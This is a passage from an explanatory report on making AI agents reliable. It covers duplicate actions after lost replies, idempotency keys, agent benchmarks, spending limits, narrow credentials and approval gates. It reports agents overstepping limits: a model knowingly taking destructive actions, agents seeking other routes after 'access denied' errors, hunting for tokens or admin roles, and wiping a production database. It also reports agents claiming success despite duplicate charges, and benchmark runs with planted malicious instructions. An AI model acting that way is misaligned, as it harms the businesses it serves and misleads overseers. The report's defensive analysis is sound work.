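The runtime can then look for the result. If it finds the email in the provider's list of sent messages, it marks the call as complete. If it finds nothing, the original call may still commit later. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* acknowledges this gap in its own method, which retries only after a check finds that the action hasn't yet succeeded.

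Li tested a stricter layer of software between the model and the services, only a few of which accepted keys. The layer added keys where it could and repeated a lookup after the documented delay. If it couldn't check a write, it blocked the retry and told the agent to contact a person. When only the reply to a completed call was lost, the layer reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 9% to zero. When the request itself arrived late, the share was 68% with the layer and 61% without it.

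For an important call, the log should therefore have a third status, "unknown", besides pending and complete. The runtime has to pass that status to the agent, which may otherwise treat the missing reply as a failure and try another way to pay the customer.

### Letting only one process resume

The algorithm assumes that a single process works through the log. If two copies of the shop's runtime restart the same task before the refund has a log entry, each can create its own key and issue its own refund. This resembles the double-clicked approval that caused up to 16 actions in Khan's tests.

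Khan's solution is to have a process claim a paused task in the shared database before resuming it. The process inserts a row that identifies the task and checkpoint. The database allows only one such row, so if two processes try to resume from the same checkpoint, one insertion succeeds and the other process stops with an error.

Khan's first version didn't work because it made the claim when LangGraph saved the manager's answer. LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the approved step is already running, so the process that lost the claim got its error after it had acted. Khan then moved the claim to when a process loads the saved state. With that change, the action happened once in each of 10 repetitions on each of two databases, and once in each of 10 repetitions with the processes on separate machines.

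A permanent claim would block recovery if the process that made it crashed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a lease, a claim that expires unless its holder renews it. But the holder might only have been frozen, and could resume after another process has taken over. Van Dongen addresses this with fencing, which gives each new attempt a higher number and has the log reject entries from older attempts. A stale process then can't record a new refund, and the algorithm requires it to record a refund before sending it. But it may have recorded a refund before the takeover and not yet sent it, so both processes still need to use the stored key.

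### REMIT

The claim is part of REMIT, a software package that Khan built to fix how frameworks resume. REMIT sits between LangGraph and the database that holds LangGraph's checkpoints. Its design includes a log of external actions, which it writes in the same transaction as the checkpoint that marks the work complete.

Khan reports three repairs in LangGraph. A manager who returns to an old checkpoint and changes "yes" to "no" now gets the result of "no". REMIT rejects malformed data instead of saving it. With the claim turned on, several simultaneous approvals release only one action. He does not list a repair for the problem that matters most for the refund, which is that completed work is repeated after a crash.

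The claim is off by default. LangGraph uses the same function to inspect a paused task as to resume it, so inspecting a task also takes the claim unless the caller marks the request as an inspection. With REMIT installed but the claim off, two processes duplicated the action in all 10 repetitions.

REMIT adds no more than 5% to the time of a simple approval test. Khan also used a program called Verus to check mathematical proofs about REMIT's recovery decisions. The proofs don't cover the whole package, and he has not formally verified the Python code that connects it to LangGraph. Like Khan's contract, REMIT doesn't cover lost replies.

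### Replay or fork after a deliberate rewind

After a crash, the shop wants the task to continue as before, so repeating an old action should return the stored result. This is a replay. Somebody who rewinds an agent on purpose may want it to do something different. Starting a new line of work is a fork, which may need a new action, and a log that always returns the old result would prevent that.

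Khan proves that no program can always tell from the request alone whether it is a repeat or the start of a new branch. Suppose a manager has approved a refund and a second, identical "yes" arrives. Nothing should happen if the network delivered the first answer twice, but the refund should run again if the manager went back to start a new branch. The program sees the same information in both cases, so it must behave the same way and will be wrong in one of them. If it chooses at random, it will still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The caller has to include a marker that identifies the request as a repeat or a new branch.

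Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence that would apply this distinction to tool calls. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and timestamps that normally change between runs. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the new call means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the stored response without repeating the action.
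- If the meaning has changed, for example because there is a new recipient, ACRFence blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch.
- If the call reuses a single-use credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

In the bank example, the second $500 transfer to Bob has a new reference number but the same recipient and amount, so ACRFence should return the first transfer's receipt. It could also recognise a reworded email, which a hash of the arguments would miss. Zheng and colleagues chose a language model for the comparison so that developers wouldn't have to describe every tool by hand.

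The ACRFence paper describes a design that had not been implemented or evaluated, so nobody knows how often its comparison would be wrong. The paper acknowledges that the model could misclassify calls or that an attacker could mislead it. If the model mistakes a second, genuine $40 refund for a replay, the agent receives a success message but the customer doesn't get the second refund. If it fails to match a reworded refund request to the original, the customer may be paid twice.

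Zheng and colleagues also don't specify who may start a new branch. If the agent can, the block offers little protection. They also don't explain what ACRFence returns if the first call went through but its response never arrived. ACRFence would then have nothing to replay, and would need an idempotency key or a lookup like any other runtime.

For a payment tool, fixed rules could make many of the same matches. A developer can specify that two refunds match if they have the same complaint number, item and amount, and test that rule before the agent uses it. ACRFence's model would be more useful for tools without such rules, if a person reviews the uncertain matches.

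## Do stronger models avoid duplicate actions on their own?

Stronger models rarely repeat an action when a lookup can show that it already went through. But when the original request is still on its way, or the service receives it twice, most cause nearly as many duplicates as weak models. The best evidence comes from Li, who proved that checking alone can't rule out a duplicate and measured what agents do in practice.

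### How LIMBO tests an agent

Li built LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its tasks come from twelve templates. In one, the agent charges several customers for an invoice and then notifies the finance team. In another, it announces a software release on two social platforms, opens a ticket and sends an email.

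In most runs, Li makes one call go wrong. The agent may get a timeout when the call never ran, when it ran but the reply was lost, or when it will run 90 seconds later. Other faults include an error message for an action that was completed, a batch that stops halfway, and a request that the service receives twice.

The agent can look up past actions, wait, or ask a simulated operator, who checks what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. It ends with a report that can list any operations it is unsure about. A ledger records every action that took effect, and ordinary code compares the ledger with what the task required, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement.

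Li ran 25,930 episodes, or attempts at a task, with nine models from five companies. Most episodes ran on a minimal runtime, and some ran on GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which developers use in practice. In all but one experiment, the instructions ended by asking the agent to perform every action exactly once.

### Strong models check before they retry

After a lost reply, the six models Li classifies as frontier duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. Two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, did so in 18%. When a completed action returned a 500 error, the rates were 8% for the frontier models and 47% for the weaker two.

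The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate action. Its second column combines the faults that an immediate lookup can settle: lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches. The frontier models are those from GPT-6 Astra to Grok 4.7.

| Model | A lookup can settle it | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
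| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned episodes because of a usage limit, so Li leaves it out of the averages.

The strong models did well after lost replies because they usually checked whether the first action had gone through before repeating it. Agents still retried when the request had never run, completing 99% of those tasks with duplicates in only 0.6%.

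The models avoided duplicates partly because their instructions told them to act "exactly once". Li removed that instruction for six models and reran the same episodes. On faults that a lookup can resolve, the duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. On late commits, it rose from 58% to 71% across all six. A shop owner who writes "refund the customer $40" without adding "once" should expect somewhat worse results than the table shows.

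The lookup also has to be up to date. When agents checked before repeating an action whose reply had been lost, they still caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases if the service's records lagged, compared with 0.8% if the records were current. When Li deleted the statements about lag from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate in a matched set of episodes rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a tool was not idempotent did not help.

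Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) found much more blind retrying than LIMBO did. Li's summary describes 81 templates for software tasks, each with two versions that timed out identically, one where the action had taken effect and one where it hadn't. Five models retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the action's status or use a stable idempotency key. This fits LIMBO's results, because LIMBO's agents could look up most of their actions and the frontier models did so.

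### Why the check fails on late commits

Two runs of the same task show how GPT-6 Astra differs from most other models. The agent had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and its request timed out while still pending. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original request went through 90 seconds after it was sent, so the announcement appeared twice. GPT-6 Astra also listed the posts and didn't find the announcement, but contacted the operator instead of posting again, so it appeared only once.

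The operator's answer was reliable partly because it came after 15 minutes, long after the original request had gone through.

Across all the models in Li's averages, the agent repeated the action within a minute of the timeout in 297 late-commit episodes, and 69% of those produced a duplicate. In another 123 episodes, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the action, and all of them produced a duplicate. Nearly all of the agents that waited made the mistake described earlier of counting the documented lag from the timeout. In 84 episodes the agent never repeated the action, and almost none of those had a duplicate.

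Frontier models caused fewer duplicates when they couldn't check whether an action had gone through. On the social platform that doesn't list existing posts, they went to the operator in 87% of the episodes with a fault that could lead to a duplicate, and caused a duplicate in 13%. When they could look up an action that had no key, the duplicate rate was 28% with current records and 31% with lagging ones. The models relied on empty lookup results, which couldn't show a request still in transit.

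Agents were no more careful with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous failure, they repeated the action without checking in 9.6% of episodes where it was irreversible, such as sending an email, and in 6.3% where it was reversible. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the models consider how much harm a mistake would do.

Redelivery led eight of the nine models to duplicate actions at nearly the same rate, because no error prompts the agent to check whether it has already acted. Frontier models attached an idempotency key in 98% of the relevant episodes where the tool accepted one, but most of LIMBO's tools don't accept one.

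Li also used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor contributes to differences in duplicate rates. For faults that a lookup can settle, the choice of language model accounted for 53% of the differences the statistical model could explain, and the service's contract (the keys and lookups it offers) accounted for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the language model for 8%. Li originally planned to analyse all these faults together and decided to separate them later, but the results match the pattern in the table.

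### When the runtime retries first

A model can't check whether an action went through before retrying it if the runtime has already sent the retry. Many software libraries automatically repeat a failed request a few times without notifying the program that uses them. Li added this behaviour to the runtime for four of the models. Exactly-once success, Li's term for the share of episodes that completed the task without repeating any action, fell from 72% to 50%. The three frontier models in this group each scored 51%.

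*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect. It ran each of twelve business workflows in pairs, once normally and once with a fault in which an action succeeded but its reply was lost. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, its paired run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time, averaged across three recovery methods.

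One of those methods repeated a failed call up to three times without checking, and it caused duplicates in 53% of runs. With newer commercial models, the rate was 66% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Sah and colleagues set the retry policy themselves, so these rates don't show that the models chose badly. In LIMBO, Gemini 3.8 Flash decided for itself whether to retry, and it caused duplicates in 14% of the episodes where a lookup could show whether the action had gone through. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that automatic retries can cause many duplicates that a model would avoid on its own.

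*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* reports that adding a check before each retry greatly reduced duplicate actions. It tested one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. There were 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method, 300 in all. At the highest fault level, the check cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

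The comparison overstates the check's benefit, because the unprotected agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The paper's figures for the customer task at low and medium fault levels also narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper describes the reduction as significant in every setting.

Its invoice results still show why a test has to count actions, not just check the final state. At the highest fault level, the unprotected agent reached the correct final state in 96% of runs, but 76% of runs contained a duplicate. In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for one that retried when the check found nothing. That difference is uncertain because the number of runs was small.

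The choice among finished runtimes made little difference in LIMBO. Duplicates occurred in 35% to 37% of the relevant episodes when all four ran GPT-5.6 Sol. This is compatible with Khan's finding that some frameworks repeat completed work after a crash, because the faults in Li's tests affected the services and never crashed the runtime. Li also restricted the three production runtimes to LIMBO's tools and gave them the same opening instructions, which removed some of the differences between them.

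### What happens when every action accepts a key

In LIMBO's original setup, only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Li created a second version in which every action that isn't already safe to repeat accepts one, and ran four models on both. With the same models and instructions, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault.

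Li then added a guard, the layer of software described earlier that attaches keys itself. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate:

| Fault | Few keys, no guard | Keys everywhere, no guard | Keys everywhere, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gets lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| A completed action returns a 500 error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| The request arrives late | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| A batch stops halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
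| The service receives the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

When every action accepted a key and the guard was on, exactly-once success reached 99% across all the faults in this experiment. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the original request without a key or retried with a different one. GPT-5.6 Sol produced no duplicates in any of the four runtimes when every action accepted a key, even without the guard.

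The guard helped much less where services didn't accept keys. It raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models, but on late commits it also raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates from 50% to 71%. GPT-6 Sol had received a message that the guard would check before any identical retry. It then went to the operator in only 3% of those episodes, down from 12%, and relied on a check that couldn't detect a request still on its way. Li suggests that guards should attach keys silently, or state that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

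Li gave one version perfect knowledge of requests still in transit to find the limit of what any runtime could do without more keys. That version reached 87%. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from services that received a request twice and accepted no key, which the caller cannot prevent.

UndoBench supports the result on keys. Sah and colleagues first had the runtime attach keys to every change, but only three of the twelve workflows used a service that recognised them. After a lost reply, the two commercial models succeeded in 33% of the runs that should have succeeded. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise keys, the success rate rose to 97%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

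Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* (2026) also suggests that avoiding duplicate actions depends on the surrounding system rather than the model. According to Li, it uses scripted agents to show that idempotency keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across retries. These results don't measure how often a language model would use the keys correctly, because a script doesn't choose its next action the way a model does.

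### Can a model pick the right key?

An idempotency key doesn't prevent a duplicate action if the model chooses the wrong key. Liu and colleagues tested this on the four software tasks in RetryBench, where the model makes a single decision after a timeout and an empty lookup. It receives the original request's key and an explanation that repeating the call with that key is safe. Its options include retrying with a key, retrying without one and leaving the matter unresolved.

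In some versions, the prompt also contained a second key, which gave no protection. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the description of that key made a large difference:

| Description of the second key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
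| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |

Other wordings gave similar results. Luna made the safe choice in 27 of 120 decisions when the second key had a name like "possible recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when it had a neutral name like "another key string". The words "recovery key" may suggest to the model that it should use the key. Explicitly stating that the key was unrelated didn't fully solve the problem, because Luna then often left the task unfinished even though a safe retry was available.

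GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the original key all 40 times under every description in the main test, so the confusion isn't universal. But all three models had their reasoning mode switched off, and Luna might do better with it on. Liu and colleagues point out that another operation's key could reach a model through a tool log. They don't estimate how often that happens, but the possibility is another reason to let the runtime control the key.

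The order of the options also affected decisions. In another test, Liu and colleagues offered no key and said little about how reliable the lookup was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks, and its cause is unclear.

A model's answer to one such question may not predict what it does over a whole task. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, a model of the same name could make up to 40 tool calls, and it duplicated the action in 65% of late-commit episodes. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent that declines to retry at one step still has many later chances to retry.

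### Faults that leave a change half finished

Most of these experiments concern a single action that either happened or didn't. Sah and colleagues also interrupted four workflows partway through a multi-step change, such as installing a new version of a service and then directing traffic to it. When the runtime simply repeated the calls, none of the runs recovered. Attaching keys to each call didn't help either, but none of these four workflows was among the three whose services recognised keys in the main test, so the result doesn't show how well keys would work if the services enforced them.

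A method that checked before retrying recovered in 26% of the runs, all in one workflow. In that workflow, a lookup showed that the new version of the service was already in place, so the runtime skipped that step and redirected the traffic. In a workflow that used Git, the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked every later command. The runtime needed to remove the file but had no instructions for doing so.

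When the fault came before anything had changed, all the methods did about equally well and caused no duplicates in runs that the agent could complete normally. Testing an agent only by refusing its connections therefore doesn't show whether it will duplicate actions. The test also has to let some calls succeed and then withhold the reply.

### What waiting costs

Li tested waiting as an alternative to keys. Whenever an agent tried to repeat a call with an unknown outcome, the runtime waited for a set time after the original request, plus the documented lag, and then checked. The table shows exactly-once success on late commits, with the average simulated length of an episode in brackets:

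| Method | Every request arrives after 90 seconds | Requests arrive after 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No added wait or guard | 39% (2.9 minutes) | 34% (2.8 minutes) |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% (3.8 minutes) | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 minutes) | 67% (6.1 minutes) |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% (49.9 minutes) |
| Keys everywhere, with guard | 93% (1.5 minutes) | 94% (1.5 minutes) |

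If a payment service guaranteed that no request could arrive more than 90 seconds late, a two-minute wait would work slightly better than keys did in this test, because agents sometimes changed their keys. Without that guarantee, waiting is slow and still leaves duplicates. Even a runtime given each request's exact arrival time needed 19.5 minutes on average in the test with variable delays. A customer in a live chat won't wait that long for news of a $40 refund, but paying a supplier's invoice can usually be delayed that long.

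### Most agents reported success anyway

In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. Someone who read only these reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

Some of these agents reported honestly but wrongly because they had no evidence of a duplicate. Either the late request arrived after their last check, or the service had received one request twice. Comparing the agent's intended actions with the service's records at the end of the day would fix those cases, but asking for a more careful report wouldn't.

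Problems that agents notice can also go uncorrected. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The runtime can also produce a final answer that no agent wrote, as it did in 26 of 58 runs of one system after the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent.

### From test rates to real rates

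The 56% duplicate rate for late commits comes from episodes in which Li deliberately placed a fault, so it doesn't mean that 56% of an agent's actions go wrong. In episodes without a fault, no agent duplicated anything. UndoBench also injected exactly one fault into each run that tested recovery, and the test of verified tool calls used preset timeout probabilities of 5%, 20% and 35%. None of these experiments measured how often real services lose replies, delay requests or receive them twice.

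That missing number largely determines how much duplicates would cost the shop. Suppose its agent sends 10,000 refund requests a month, each for $40, and one in 1,000 arrives late. If the agent duplicates 56% of those ten refunds, the shop loses about $224 a month. If only one request in 100,000 arrives late, the shop pays one extra refund about every year and a half. The shop can estimate its rate by recording every call that ends without a clear reply and looking up each one at the payment service a day later. To catch redelivery, it also has to compare its successful calls with the service's records.

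The 56% is an average over the actions Li put into LIMBO, some of which accept keys or are harmless to repeat. For example, LIMBO's refund tool only refunds a charge in full and rejects a second attempt, so it can't pay a customer twice. The shop's partial refunds are riskier, and if its payment service accepted no keys, their rate could be well above 56%.

The ranking of the models is also less certain than it looks in the table, because Li's tasks come from only twelve templates. For late commits, the 95% interval runs from 13% to 42% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 63% for GPT-6 Sol, so the two may not differ. Running the same templates more often wouldn't narrow these intervals much, since runs of one template tend to have the same outcome. UndoBench has the same weakness because it has only twelve workflows.

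Li planned the main comparison of models in advance but later added the tests of using keys everywhere, waiting, and omitting the "exactly once" sentence. Li plans to release the code and data on publication, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments yet. The simulated operator also always told the truth. The duplicate rate hardly changed when the operator never answered, but a customer is still left waiting for $40 if the agent escalates and gets no reply.

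## How can the largest possible damage be limited in advance?

An operator who can't rule out faulty refunds can still limit what they could cost. The largest possible loss is the cap on each action, times the number of actions per minute, times the number of minutes until someone stops the agent:

L_max = c × r × t

Suppose the shop caps each refund at $100, its runtime sends at most ten a minute, and a person needs 30 minutes to notice that something is wrong. The agent can then lose at most $30,000. The calculation doesn't need an estimate of how likely the agent is to fail. The table shows what happens when one number changes:

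| Change | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 × 10 × 30 | $30,000 |
| The cap falls to $40 | $40 × 10 × 30 | $12,000 |
| The runtime sends one refund a minute | $100 × 1 × 30 | $3,000 |
| Nobody looks for eight hours | $100 × 10 × 480 | $480,000 |
| The payment service pays out at most $1,000 a day | The daily limit applies first | $1,000 |

The time until someone notices a fault is the hardest factor to control, because the fault may start after everyone has gone home. A daily limit at the payment service makes that time matter much less. If the limit is $1,000, the agent reaches it after ten $100 refunds, and the service rejects the rest that day. A fault that runs past midnight can cost a second $1,000, and one that nobody notices for a month can still cost $30,000.

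How well a refund limit works also depends on which system counts the refunds. If a queue delivers one refund request twice, the runtime counts one refund while the customer receives two. If the shop runs two copies of the runtime, each may send ten refunds a minute, for a total of twenty. A limit in the payment service on the total it pays out covers both cases.

### Where the bound fails

The formula works only if each action has a maximum cost and the costs add up. Neither is true of a disclosure. If the agent emails a list of 20,000 customers to a stranger, it has taken only one action, and stopping it a minute later doesn't help. The stranger can copy the list any number of times, and nobody can reliably estimate the harm in dollars beforehand.

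The formula also fails when an effect spreads to other systems. Suppose the agent changes the price of a $100 product to $1. This takes a single database write and no refund, but the website then sells the product for $1 to everyone who orders it. The loss depends on how many people order before the shop corrects the price, not on how fast the agent acts.

One command can also affect thousands of targets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked the commands, but a rate limit of ten per minute would have let them through. The operator of such an agent has to limit what it can reach and how many records one call may affect.

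### Limits in the service and instructions in the prompt

A shop can limit an agent's refunds to $1,000 a day more reliably through the payment service than through the agent's prompt. The payment service checks each request with ordinary code, so it applies the limit regardless of why the model sent the request. If the limit is only in the prompt, the model may lose count, especially if several copies of the agent work at once and none has the others' totals. It may also follow a customer's message that contradicts the limit.

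The PocketOS agent was given written rules against destructive commands. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as saying that both the coding tool's built-in rules and his company's project rules failed.

Instructions do reduce mistakes. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tested agents in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources that invited errors. Every task had a safe way to finish. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The table gives the share of unwanted outcomes:

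| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Sending out private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy removed about four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. It helped GPT-6 Astra less and had no measurable effect on Astra's leaks of private data. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, so these rates should be well above those in ordinary use. But an agent that had been told when to ask for permission still made some transactions without it, and only a limit outside the model caps the resulting losses.

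Anthropic's models have also become less destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the company's tests, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS incident) and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* described that model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". The companies use different tests, so their figures don't show whose models are safer.

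In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware it was overstepping. If so, a more explicit rule in the prompt would not necessarily have stopped it.

A model may also look for a way around a barrier. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents ran into obstacles such as "access denied" errors in mostly low-stakes office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried another route to the same result in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A limit on the refund tool therefore gives little protection if the same credential can also issue store credit or send a bank transfer.

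### Narrowly scoped credentials

The principle of least privilege says that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies it to agents that pass work to one another. Each time a person or agent delegates a task, the recipient's authority may shrink but never grow. An agent's effective authority is whatever every member of the chain was allowed to do:

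A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Each C is one member's set of unexpired permissions. Suppose a manager who can refund any amount lets a planning agent refund up to $100. If the planner then tells a second agent that it may refund up to $500, the second agent can still refund only $100, because the planner never had authority for more.

Tallam tested the core of a program that applies this rule, and no agent gained authority in any trial. Tallam argues for the broader safety claims but does not formally prove them, and leaves tests with live agents to later work.

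A narrow credential stops the shop's refund agent from deleting products or changing prices, but not from refunding the wrong customer, because its permissions allow that request. It also doesn't prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email can email the records to a stranger. Tallam therefore proposes rules based on the whole session, so that an agent can't send messages outside the company after reading confidential data.

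The operator also has to consider credentials that the agent might find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. In another case that Anthropic describes, a user requested read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. So the refund agent should not run on a machine that holds the owner's master key, and it should not have permission to create credentials.

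### Separate test and production accounts

An agent that is only trying out a change is safest with a credential that production systems don't accept. Anthropic's list of typical honest mistakes includes an agent assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. If testing and production use separate accounts, that mistake causes an error message instead of damage.

A label such as "staging" in a file name doesn't give this protection, because the agent can misread or ignore it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a working environment with a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Antipov called the case a lesson in the consequences of unrestricted rights.

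Separating test from production doesn't limit the damage an agent can do when its job is in production. The shop can test its refund agent for weeks with a payment account that moves no real money, but the agent will need a live credential to handle the first real complaint.

### Spending and rate limits

A rate limit gives people time to react. At ten refunds a minute, the shop can lose up to $1,000 before anyone finishes reading the first alert, while at one a minute, somebody might step in after it has lost $200. Unlike a rate limit, a spending limit caps the total loss even if nobody steps in.

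The service that enforces a refund limit has to check the day's total and reserve the new amount in one step. Suppose a shop limits refunds to $1,000 a day and has already refunded $900 when 16 copies of the runtime check the total at the same moment. If each reads $900 and then sends a $100 refund, the shop pays out another $1,600, bringing the day's total to $2,500. If the check also reserves the amount, only the first request fits within the limit.

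If the payment service offers no daily limit on refunds, the shop can put a small program of its own between the agent and the service. That program holds the real credential, keeps a running total of the day's refunds and forwards only requests that stay within the shop's limit. The agent must have no other route to the payment service, and the program has to run under an account that the agent can't change.

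Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. A shop that owes its customers $900 in refunds on a normal day will exceed a $1,000 daily limit whenever a delivery van has an accident. A faulty agent can also use up the limit early in the day, so customers with genuine claims must wait until the next day for their refunds. The shop can raise the limit and accept a larger possible loss, or have a person approve refunds above it.

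Consumer products are only beginning to offer such limits for agents. The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet* describes a service that OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is initially available to US subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive individual plan who use its always-on agents, called dots. Before each purchase, the user checks the goods, the total and the card, and confirms with a face scan or fingerprint. The payment network issues a token to replace the card details only after this confirmation. OpenAI expects users to later delegate purchases completely, with spending limits, product categories and time periods set in advance.

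### Delayed deletion and isolated backups

A service that uses delayed deletion, also called soft delete, hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway's API has worked this way since the PocketOS incident.

The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The agent's credential must also not allow it to erase the hidden data immediately. The delay applies only to what the service treats as a deletion. If an agent overwrites every customer's address with a blank, the service treats that as an ordinary update, which takes effect at once.

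Backups can restore overwritten data too, provided the agent can't reach them. They belong in another account, under a credential that no agent has, and preferably in storage that blocks deletions for a fixed period.

Isolated backups limit how much data the shop can lose, much as the formula does for money, though they don't help after a disclosure. If the shop makes a backup every night, a deletion can destroy at most about a day of records. For gradual damage, the age of the oldest backup also matters. If an agent has been corrupting addresses for ten days and the shop keeps backups for seven, every copy contains some of the damage. The shop should also practise restoring its backups, since an unreadable one protects nothing.

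### Whether to ask a person first

An approval gate pauses certain calls until a person allows them. It is the only control here that might catch a $40 refund to the wrong customer, because a person can compare the complaint with the order. It is hard to decide which calls should require approval.

Waghmare and Sufi compared several rules on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two existing benchmarks. In 949 runs, what the agent read included malicious instructions planted as part of the benchmark. The other 1,209 runs contained no attack. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the success to a particular action.

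Under the simplest rule, the agent asks for approval before every change but never before a read. One session guard builds on the five reversibility classes. Once the agent has read data, the guard also treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the call goes only to approved destinations.

| When the rule asks | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
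|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, treating web reads as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard paused 11 more attack actions than the simple rule, with nine more requests. All 11 depended on how the guard treats web visits. Fetching a page can leak data because an agent can put a secret in the page's address. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard did no better than the simple rule.

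Either rule would interrupt people often, about 1.6 times per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the guard. At that rate, a shop with 500 complaints a day would receive nearly 800 requests a day.

This was a replay of old recordings, so nobody made any decisions. A person would have been asked in all 29 cases, but might not have refused.

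### Do people read the requests?

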